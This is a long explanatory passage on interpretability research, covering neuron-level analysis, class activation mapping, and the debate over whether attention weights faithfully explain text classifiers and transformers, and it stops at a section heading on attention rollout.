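# Making parts of a neural network interpretable: attention, autoencoder latent spaces and other built-in components

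## What it means to build transparency into part of a network

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Much of the work in this field tries to explain finished networks. In another approach, designers replace or add one component, such as a layer or a kind of neuron, so that people can learn something by inspecting it, and leave the rest of the design alone. Attention layers, the latent spaces of autoencoders, concept layers and sparse weights can all serve this purpose, although engineers adopted some of them for unrelated reasons.

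### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It works in layers. Each unit in a layer (a neuron) takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. In a dense layer, every neuron receives every number from the layer before. In a convolutional layer, a common kind for images, each neuron receives numbers from only a small patch, and the layer applies the same weights at every position.

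Nobody decides what a given weight or activation should stand for. Training adjusts all the weights together, step by step, to reduce the error of the output, and it doesn't reward a hidden layer for being interpretable. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Even the order of the neurons is arbitrary, since swapping two neurons in a dense layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same. An activation of 3.7 in neuron 512 therefore means nothing by itself. To find out what a neuron does, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common.

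### Polysemantic neurons, superposition, circuits and ablation

Some neurons respond to inputs that have nothing obvious in common. One neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and because of them it is risky to label a neuron with a single word.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (internal representations of concepts) than it has neurons by having features share neurons. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles, so features can overlap with only a little interference. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also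 appear in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that carries out one behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a language model processing text that contains "Aunt Sally" and, later, "Aunt" again. One attention head (a unit that moves information between words) records which word came before each word. A second head uses that record to find the word that followed "Aunt" last time, which makes "Sally" the likely continuation. The parts of a circuit can also be single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with plain neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations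 in a larger set of units.

Researchers check whether a part matters through ablation, which means switching the part off and seeing what changes. They can set its output to zero or, as Kadem and Zheng explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), to its average over a dataset, which is less likely to put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. A small effect does not prove that the part does nothing. If two heads do the same job, removing only one changes little, even though removing both changes a lot.

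Work of this kind reopened the question of polysemantic neurons in late 2026. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image classifier. Cammarata also estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, measured how often a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment, and found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure is narrower, because a neuron could still do different jobs on different occasions.

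In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that a reader could ignore most neurons most of the time. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Single neurons may well be easier to label than most researchers believed, but following a whole computation through them can still get harder as models grow.

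### Explaining a model, building in a component, or making all of it readable

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to one input, records how the output shifts and fits a simple linear model to the results. That linear model is the explanation, and it plays no part in the network's computation.

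In a fully interpretable model, a person can follow the whole path from input to output. Examples include short decision trees and additive models. An additive model's output is a constant plus a separate curve for each input, f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, so a reader can plot the curves and add up the values. Some researchers prefer fully interpretable models on principle.

A built-in component lies in between. It helps compute the output and its designers intend people to interpret it, but the layers around it may remain opaque. Designers can fix the meaning of certain units in advance, for instance by forcing a classifier to predict named concepts before it predicts a class. Or they can constrain only the structure, say by setting most weights to zero, and then examine what the units have come to represent.

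In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish built-in from post-hoc methods by a test they call causal necessity. A method is intrinsic, their word for built-in, if its interpretable components lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them changes the output. A probe, such as a small classifier trained to detect grammatical number in a network's activations, is post-hoc because the network runs exactly the same without it. A layer whose units stand for concepts is intrinsic if every prediction must pass through it. Changing "has wings" from 1 to 0 in such a layer may change the predicted animal.

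The test determines whether a component lies on the computation path, but not whether people can understand it, since the neurons of an ordinary network lie on that path too. Some hybrid designs also let part of the information bypass the readable layer through a side channel, which improves accuracy. Gao and colleagues still class these designs as intrinsic, although the explanation matches the computation less closely. Interpretability therefore comes in degrees. A component may carry all or only some of the information that reaches the output, and its units may have precise or vague meanings.

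### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing, even if it is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes a sentence to explain each of a model's decisions. The sentences will tend to sound right because training rewards the generator for imitating human explanations, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation. If a judge receives such a sentence with a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the sentence for the model's reasoning, its plausibility does harm.

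Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to pass the same tests for built-in components as for post-hoc methods. Gao and colleagues, whose survey favours intrinsic designs, also warn that built-in explanations can look plausible and still misrepresent the model. Human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell would already understand the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a better test, which is to randomise the model's weights. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have been an explanation of that model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful on every input, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

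### A worked example: class activation mapping

Class activation mapping is a small change to an image classifier that makes part of its computation exactly readable. Classifiers such as AlexNet and VGGnet, both widely used in the 2010s, have a stack of convolutional layers followed by several dense layers. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers that measure how strongly a learned pattern is present in each region of the image. The dense layers then mix all these numbers, so it is impossible to say what each region contributed.

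Suppose a neuron outputs a + b − 5 when that is positive and zero otherwise, where a comes from one region and b from another. With a = 4 and b = 3, the output is 2. Setting either one to zero reduces the output to 0, so each region seems responsible for the whole 2, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took the dense layers out. In their place they put an average over positions, followed by a single layer with one weight per feature map for each class. For one class, let fₖ(p) be the value of feature map k at position p, wₖ the weight of that map, and N the number of positions. The class score is then

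S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σₚ fₖ(p) = (1/N) Σₚ M(p), with M(p) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p).

The second form follows from the first because the order of addition makes no difference: one can add over maps first and over positions afterwards. M is the class activation map. (Zhou and colleagues write the average as a plain sum, without the 1/N, and set the layer's constant term to zero.)

Take a 2-by-2 grid, two feature maps, and a class "dog" with weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1.

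| Region | f₁ | f₂ | M = 3f₁ − f₂ | Contribution to score (M ÷ 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |

The network averages the maps first, which gives 2 and 1, and computes 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. The contributions of the four regions also add up to 5, without any approximation. The top left region supplies most of the evidence for "dog", and the top right region counts against it.

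The change made the networks less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the top guess was wrong for 33.4 percent of images with VGGnet, up from 31.2, and for 35.0 percent with GoogLeNet, up from 31.9. AlexNet's error rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, then fell to 44.9 when Zhou and colleagues added two convolutional layers. The maps also located objects well. With no training on object positions, the best network had a localisation error of 37.1 percent, against 34.2 for a version of AlexNet that had such training. This error is measured against boxes drawn by people, so it tests whether the maps highlight the places where a person would look. The claim that the maps are faithful to the score depends instead on the algebra.

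The algebra holds only for this design. Grad-CAM, a popular post-hoc method, produces similar maps for networks that keep their dense layers. It gives each feature map one coefficient for all positions, even where later layers treat positions differently. Suppose that in the example a dense layer multiplied the top two values of the first map by 3 and the bottom two by 0, so that the bottom half contributed nothing. Grad-CAM would average the four weights to 1.5, apply that to the whole map and assign a contribution of 3 to each bottom region.

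Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a classifier with some weights fixed at zero so that the bottom 24 percent of the image could not affect the output. They then gave it pictures with one object in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable strip. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives also highlighted large parts of the lower area. These heatmaps look plausible because there is an object under the bright patch, but they are wrong about the model. Grad-CAM had earlier passed the test with randomised weights, so passing one test of faithfulness is weak evidence that a method will pass another. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, fixed the fault by multiplying weights and activations position by position. They proved that the result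 is exact for any convolutional network that ends in one dense layer, and that it matches the original map on Zhou and colleagues' design.

Even there, the sum is exact only from the last feature maps onward. Each number in those maps is the product of many layers and can depend on much of the photograph. Anyone who stretches a 14-by-14 map over the photograph assumes that each position in the map corresponds to the same position in the photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", though one with some basis, since convolutional layers largely preserve location. The map also doesn't identify the patterns, so it shows that the top left region favours "dog" but not whether fur or a collar was the reason.

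*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) extended the readable part of the network back toward the image. In its BagNets, each feature depends only on a small square of the photograph, so the score for a class is an exact sum of contributions from identifiable pieces of the image. With squares 33 pixels wide, the right class was among the top five guesses for 87.6 percent of ImageNet images; with squares 17 pixels wide, the figure fell to 80.5 percent. Evidence for the tench, a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up. It is still unclear how the network turns each square into a number.

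A built-in component makes only part of a network's computation readable, and the layers before and after that part can stay opaque. In class activation mapping, the readable part runs from the last feature maps to the class score. All the convolutional layers before it are opaque, and the only step after it is a standard formula that turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. A component in the middle of a network has opaque layers on both sides.

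## Attention weights and the tests of whether they explain predictions

An attention layer takes a weighted average over the positions of its input, such as the words of a text, and computes new weights for each input. Engineers adopted attention because it made translation systems and text classifiers more accurate, but the weights are also easy to display. Colouring each word of a film review by its weight seems to show which words the network relied on, and by the mid-2010s many researchers were interpreting the weights that way. From 2019, several groups tested this interpretation. Most of their evidence concerns recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. Transformers, which are networks with many attention layers, have since replaced them.

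### One attention layer, step by step

In the classifiers that these groups tested, the attention layer came between an encoder and a single dense layer that produced the prediction. The encoder turned each word into a list of numbers, called the word's hidden state. It was usually a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text from both ends and carries information from word to word, so each word's hidden state could reflect any other word in the text.

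Let hₜ be the hidden state at position t. The attention layer first gives each position a score sₜ. In the common "additive" version, sₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ), where v and W hold numbers that training sets and tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The layer averages the hidden states with these weights, c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ. For a task with two classes, the final layer outputs σ(w · c + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a probability. Because the weights add up to 1, the number inside σ is itself an average over positions:

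w · c + b = Σₜ αₜ uₜ, with uₜ = w · hₜ + b.

Here uₜ, the value of position t, is what the final layer would compute if that position had all the weight.

Suppose a text has three words with attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 and nearly equal value vectors. Each increase of 1 in the score multiplies the attention weight by e, or about 2.72.

| Position | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
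| First | 2 | 0.665 | 1.0 | 0.665 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 1.1 | 0.269 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | 0.9 | 0.081 |

The products add up to 1.015, which gives a prediction of about 0.73. Reversing the weights, so that the first word gets 0.090 and the third gets 0.665, changes the sum to 0.958 and the prediction to about 0.72. A heatmap would now highlight the third word instead of the first, but the prediction barely changes because all three values are close to 1. With values of 3, 0 and −1, the same reversal would change the prediction from 0.87 to 0.40. How much the weights affect the prediction depends on how much the values differ, and a heatmap does not show the values.

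Nearly equal values are common in real recurrent classifiers. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, computed the prediction that such a classifier would make from each position alone. On AG News, a set of news articles, single positions gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887 in the cases that the classifier got right. The LSTM had copied information about the predicted class into the hidden states of most words, including words unrelated to the topic.

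### Jain and Wallace: weak correlations and interchangeable weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained LSTM classifiers on film reviews, news articles, newsgroup posts, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. They also included question answering and natural language inference, in which the network judges whether one sentence follows from another.

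They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a small change to a word's input. They held the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and at 0.4 about 70 percent of pairs agree. With the LSTM encoder, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Attention weights agreed about as weakly with leave-one-out importance, the change in the output after deleting a word.

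Much of the problem seemed to come from the encoder. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, so that attention averages over representations of individual words without their context, τ between the attention weights and the gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suggested that a recurrent encoder causes a mismatch because the network computes its weights from hidden states that may reflect the whole text, while the heatmap assigns each weight to a single word.

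Gradients and leave-one-out scores also have faults, and Jain and Wallace did not treat either as ground truth. They acknowledged too that a long text contains many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on almost every dataset those two agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either.

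To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed, shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was small for many texts, even where one word had held most of the weight. In one negative film review, the network put most of the weight on "waste" and gave a positive rating a probability of 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

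Jain and Wallace then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals for each text, while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions that runs from 0 to about 0.69. For many texts, the divergence came close to the maximum. In the review just mentioned, nearly all the weight could sit on "was" instead of "waste" with no visible effect on the prediction. They argued that the two words cannot both be the main reason for the output, so a heatmap that highlights either is misleading.

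The exception was a task of deciding from a discharge summary whether a patient had diabetes, where moving the weights in positive cases changed the prediction a great deal. Jain and Wallace supposed that a few words in those summaries determine the answer, so the values at those positions differ sharply from the rest. Tutek and Šnajder later measured how shuffling the weights affects accuracy, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds. They also found large differences between tasks. Shuffling lowered an LSTM classifier's F1 by 3.9 points on AG News but by 22.4 points on a task of telling chronic from acute anaemia. On the diabetes task, every change to the weights reduced F1 to zero. Shuffling can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on some tasks, even in recurrent networks.

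### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called the correlation results convincing but objected on two grounds to the experiments with substitute weights.

Their first objection was that a network computes its attention weights using parameters trained together with the encoder and the final layer, so the weights cannot vary freely. Jain and Wallace set the weights without using those parameters and searched separately for each text, so they never showed that any single trained network would produce the substitutes. It was unsurprising that they found some, because an average film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words, and therefore 179 weights to adjust, with only one output to preserve. Jain and Wallace had themselves conceded that such weights might be unlikely under the attention layer's own parameters.

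The other objection was that an explanation does not have to be the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that people offer attention weights as one explanation of a prediction, so a second set of weights that gives the same output does not make the first set wrong.

Wiegreffe and Pinter backed their reply with four experiments. The simplest tested whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training a version of each classifier with its attention weights fixed at equal values. On AG News this version reached an F1 of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, and on a second news task the scores were 0.934 and 0.942. Because learned attention made so little difference on these two datasets, they dropped both, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task the difference was larger, 0.706 against 0.775. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*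 (2019) made a similar comparison and concluded that text classification may be a poor task for judging attention, because equal weights barely hurt performance on it. This weakens the general case against attention as an explanation, but it also means that many published heatmaps for text classifiers showed a part that the classifier could have done without.

Next they measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training the same network from eight different random starting points. The weights were much the same each time on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, but varied widely for patients without diabetes. Since ordinary retraining also produces large differences for those patients, the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for them are less impressive.

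The third experiment addressed the first objection. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, an adversary, with an objective that rewarded both agreement with the original network's predictions and distance from its attention weights, balanced by a constant. The adversary had to produce its weights for all texts from one set of parameters. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries whose weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4, on a scale that ends at 0.69, with no real loss of F1 (on IMDb, for example, 0.906 against 0.902 for the original). Greater divergence reduced F1 substantially on some tasks. On the diabetes task, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, but on SST it fell very little. So a trained network can produce quite different weights for the same predictions, as Jain and Wallace had supposed, though not as different as the text-by-text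 search had suggested.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test used a diagnostic network that processes each word without access to its neighbours and averages the results with weights from an outside source. If those weights are higher for informative words, the network should classify well. Its F1 scores were as follows.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the adversary |
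|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Weights from the LSTM were better guides than the ones the simple network could learn for itself. The adversary's weights were much worse guides than the LSTM's on every dataset except anaemia, and on SST and IMDb they were worse even than equal weights. The diabetes row overstates the contrast, because the adversary behind it was a poorer classifier to begin with. The rows for SST and IMDb are cleaner evidence: there the adversaries classified nearly as well as the originals, and still their weights were bad guides. (Wiegreffe and Pinter put the exception for anaemia down to texts with a handful of telling words, which kept that adversary's weights closer to the original's.)

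This is good evidence that training makes attention weights informative about the text, but weaker evidence that the weights explain the LSTM's predictions. An LSTM can put a high weight on an informative word and also spread that word's information across all the other hidden states, so its output would hardly change if the weight went elsewhere.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, looked for the same link without a second network. They grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weight and estimated the mutual information between each group and the output, which measures how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the prediction. With an LSTM encoder and additive attention, hidden states with higher-ranked weights consistently shared more information with the output. Scaled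 dot-product attention, the type that transformers use, did less well in their classifiers. With every type of attention, the order of the weights was unreliable when they were close together. Because the study pooled each rank over a whole dataset, its result describes a tendency and does not show that the heatmap for any one text is reliable.

### Erasing positions one by one

Both papers had compared attention weights with the words of the text. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They checked whether the weights at least rank the hidden states, the attention layer's direct inputs, by their effect on the output. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the rest so that they again added up to 1, and ran the final layer again. In the worked example, erasing the first word, which has two thirds of the weight, leaves weights of 0.731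 and 0.269 on the other two and changes the prediction only from 0.734 to 0.740.

They tested classifiers with five or ten classes on questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. Some networks applied attention to whole sentences and others to single words. Erasing the position with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. So the weights carry some information about importance. But the changes were often tiny. In 84 to 90 percent of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class, although these networks typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

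Serrano and Smith then erased positions in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention weight usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight did better. For every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the class first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. This may be because, in the single-layer formula, the gradient with respect to αₜ is proportional to uₜ, which a heatmap leaves out. Weight times gradient is proportional to αₜuₜ, the position's contribution to the sum, and ranking by this product often needed the fewest erasures.

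Even with the better rankings, changing the predicted class often required removing a large part of the text. In networks with attention over single words, it could require erasing most of several hundred positions. An explanation that long is of little use to a reader, even if it is correct.

The encoder again made a large difference. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, in which each hidden state depends only on a few neighbouring words, far fewer erasures were needed to change the model's decision. With no encoder, even fewer were needed, and attention weights ranked positions about as well as gradients or better. These results fit Jain and Wallace's finding about averaging encoders and indicate that the problem lies mainly in the layers before attention.

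### A weight cannot count against a prediction

Attention weights are never negative, but values can be, so a word with a high weight may push the output away from the predicted class. Suppose the three values in the worked example were −0.5, 3 and 3. The weighted sum would be 0.67 and the prediction 0.66, on the positive side. The first word would still have the largest weight, so a reader of the heatmap would take it for the main reason for the positive prediction, even though it lowers that prediction.

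Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test removes or masks the part of the input with the largest explanation weight and checks whether the network's confidence in its prediction falls. The explanation fails if the weight was positive but the confidence rises. They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, using LSTM and convolutional networks for text and some transformers for questions about images.

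Raw attention weights failed in 31 percent of cases on Yelp reviews, 28 percent on AG News and 40 percent on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient cut the failures to 2, 3 and 6 percent, respectively. The standard measures of faithfulness did not detect these failures because they average over many words, so a wrong direction at the top of the ranking has little effect on the result.

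Liu and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to the missing sign, but their own breakdown suggests that this is only part of the cause. Giving each weight only the sign of its gradient lowered the failure rate on AG News from 28 to 18 percent. Multiplying each weight by the size of its gradient instead, which left all the weights positive, lowered it to 7 percent. This is probably because the size of the gradient changes which word ranks highest. Raw attention often selects a word that has hardly any effect on the prediction, so whether confidence rises or falls slightly after its removal is nearly random.

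### Training the weights to be more faithful

If encoders spread each word's information over the whole text, one remedy is to change how they are trained. Tutek and Šnajder penalized the distance between each hidden state hₜ and the input vector eₜ for the same word, using the term δ/T · Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖², where T is the length of the text and δ is a constant. In another version, they hid some words at random and also trained the encoder to fill them in, which it can do only if its hidden states keep information about particular words.

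The penalty changed the network in the intended direction. Shuffling the attention weights now lowered F1 by 18.0 points on SST, up from 5.0, and by 43.3 points on IMDb, up from 13.4. The penalty itself lowered F1 by about one point or less on those two datasets. On AG News, the average position alone now gave the predicted class a probability of 0.615, down from 0.887, so neutral words no longer determined the prediction on their own. Attaching the input vector to each hidden state without the penalty made little difference on most tasks, presumably because nothing forced the final layer to use it.

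Sensitivity to shuffling rules out many alternative weightings, but it does not prove that the remaining one is faithful, because it may still rank the words incorrectly. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledged that their method is not foolproof. Their trials with deeper encoders also give reason for caution, because the attention weights mattered less when more processing came before the attention layer. With three LSTM layers instead of one, shuffling an ordinary classifier's attention weights lowered its score by 0 to 1.4 points on the four tasks they tried.

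In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) gave every word in the vocabulary a learned score that does not depend on context. They multiplied each word's term in the attention-weighted average by its score, so that c = Σₜ αₜ sₓₜ hₜ, where sₓₜ here is the score of the word at position t. Accuracy stayed about the same. They then deleted the word that each ranking put first and counted how often the predicted class changed. With the simplest version of their method and additive attention, this figure rose from 11.7 to 14.0 percent for rankings by weight times gradient, but fell from 8.4 to 7.3 percent for rankings by raw weight, which is what people usually display. The gradient with respect to a weight now includes the word's own score, which probably accounts for most of the gain in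 the weight-times-gradient rankings.

A third group, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), used human annotations to train attention weights in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*. Annotators had marked the words that express one party's feeling about another, such as "respect" in "I respect my collaborator". An extra term in the training objective penalised attention weights that differed from these annotations. The classifier improved by 4 to 8 points, and a small number of marked examples produced half of the gain.

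Attention weights trained to match human choices will look plausible whether or not they are faithful, so Zhong and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the classifier's confidence, then checked how far down the attention ranking that word fell. On one of their tasks, ordinary attention did not focus on the words the classifier relied on, and training with the human-marked words corrected this. Such training may work best where one or two words decide the answer, as they do in these sentences.

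A training penalty can also make attention weights misleading. Tutek and Šnajder describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to words they knew were relevant, and accuracy hardly fell. A developer could therefore train a classifier that relies on, say, words revealing a person's gender while giving those words almost no attention weight.

### Tests on newer models

The 2019 papers mostly studied encoders used for classification, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that their results may not apply to language models that generate text. Some recent work has revisited parts of the dispute using current architectures.

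*Contribution Weights* (2026) ran an erasure test on transformers. It ranked the words in mathematics problems and other texts by each of several measures, removed growing shares of them in that order, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. For every model, dataset and removal rate in the comparison, raw attention weights identified the important words less well than "contribution weights", which also take into account the size and direction of the vector that each attention weight multiplies. The result agrees with the worked example and with Serrano and Smith that this vector matters as well as the weight. Transformers raise further difficulties because they stack many attention layers, each with several sets of weights.

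*CVTA* (2026) reaches a more favourable verdict on a model that forecasts irregular time series using attention over the measured variables. The test sets the weights of either the three most attended or the three least attended variables to zero, rescales the others and compares the forecasting errors. Removing the least attended variables had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that the weights are "indeed faithful". This is a weak test. Attention in Serrano and Smith's text classifiers also passed a comparison of high weights with lower ones, but did poorly when compared with other rankings. A forecaster with a few distinct variables may well have more trustworthy weights than a text classifier with hundreds of mixed hidden states, but showing this would require comparing attention with other rankings.

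### What the dispute settled

The two sides of the 2019 debate ended up agreeing on more of the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Attention weights in recurrent text classifiers correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and quite different weights can accompany the same predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, gives the second point as the standard objection to treating the weights as explanations, since the output does not determine them uniquely. Both sides also accept that training does not produce the weights at random, and that they are more dependable when each hidden state depends mainly on its own word.

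Whether attention counts as explanation depends on what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished a plausible account of a decision from a faithful one. If a plausible account is enough, the existence of alternatives is no objection, and heatmaps should be judged by asking people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. If an explanation has to identify what was responsible for the output, Wiegreffe and Pinter granted that it makes sense to demand uniqueness and that their own adversarial models should make researchers cautious. They also argued that attention offers partial transparency. This is clearly right in one respect, since an attention weight is, by construction, the exact share of a hidden state in the average. Readers go wrong when they assume, without noticing, that a hidden state stands for the word at its position, or that its share of the average measures its effect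 on the prediction.

Attention is still defended on the grounds that an explanation need not be the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses this argument to justify showing which sentences of a legal case received the most attention, and also checks how predictions change without those sentences. The check is more important, because the argument only answers the objection raised by the tests with shuffled and adversarial weights, that other explanations would have served equally well. It does not help when erasing the highlighted words leaves the prediction unchanged or makes the network more confident, because the explanation is then wrong about what drove the output.

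## What attention maps show in a transformer with many layers

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer. BERT-base, a widely studied transformer for reading text, has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, so one sentence produces 144 attention maps. Each map records one step of the computation exactly, but it is a poor guide to which words influenced the output.

### Queries, keys, values and the residual stream

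A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. An attention head uses learned matrices to turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. It scores every pair of positions by multiplying the query at position i with the key at position j, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

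where d is the length of the query and key lists. An attention map shows these weights as a grid. Row i belongs to the position that is reading, column j to the position it reads from, and each row adds up to 1. Models that generate text also use a causal mask, which prevents a position from reading later ones.

The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Both steps are linear, so the output at position i is a weighted sum, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) is the value at position j multiplied by the output matrix. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector already at position i. A feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then adds its own output. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Much of its content after any layer was already there before that layer and did not pass through the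 layer's attention weights.

### Weight times value

Suppose a head gives three positions the same weights as in the earlier worked example, but their transformed values differ in size.

| Position | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| Second | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.490 |
| Third | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The map highlights the first position, but the second supplies about 81 percent of the output.

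Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this product in BERT, using the length of the vector αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) as the contribution of position j. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on [SEP], a marker that separates two passages, and that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. On 992 extracts from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the large weights on [SEP] went with short value vectors, so the marker contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], against −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

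They also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words in a way that attention maps don't show. Rarer words tended to have longer value vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's average attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

Length is still an imperfect measure of contribution, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. The contribution weights described earlier also account for direction. But both measures cover only the output of one attention layer and don't capture what later layers do with it.

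### Attention rollout

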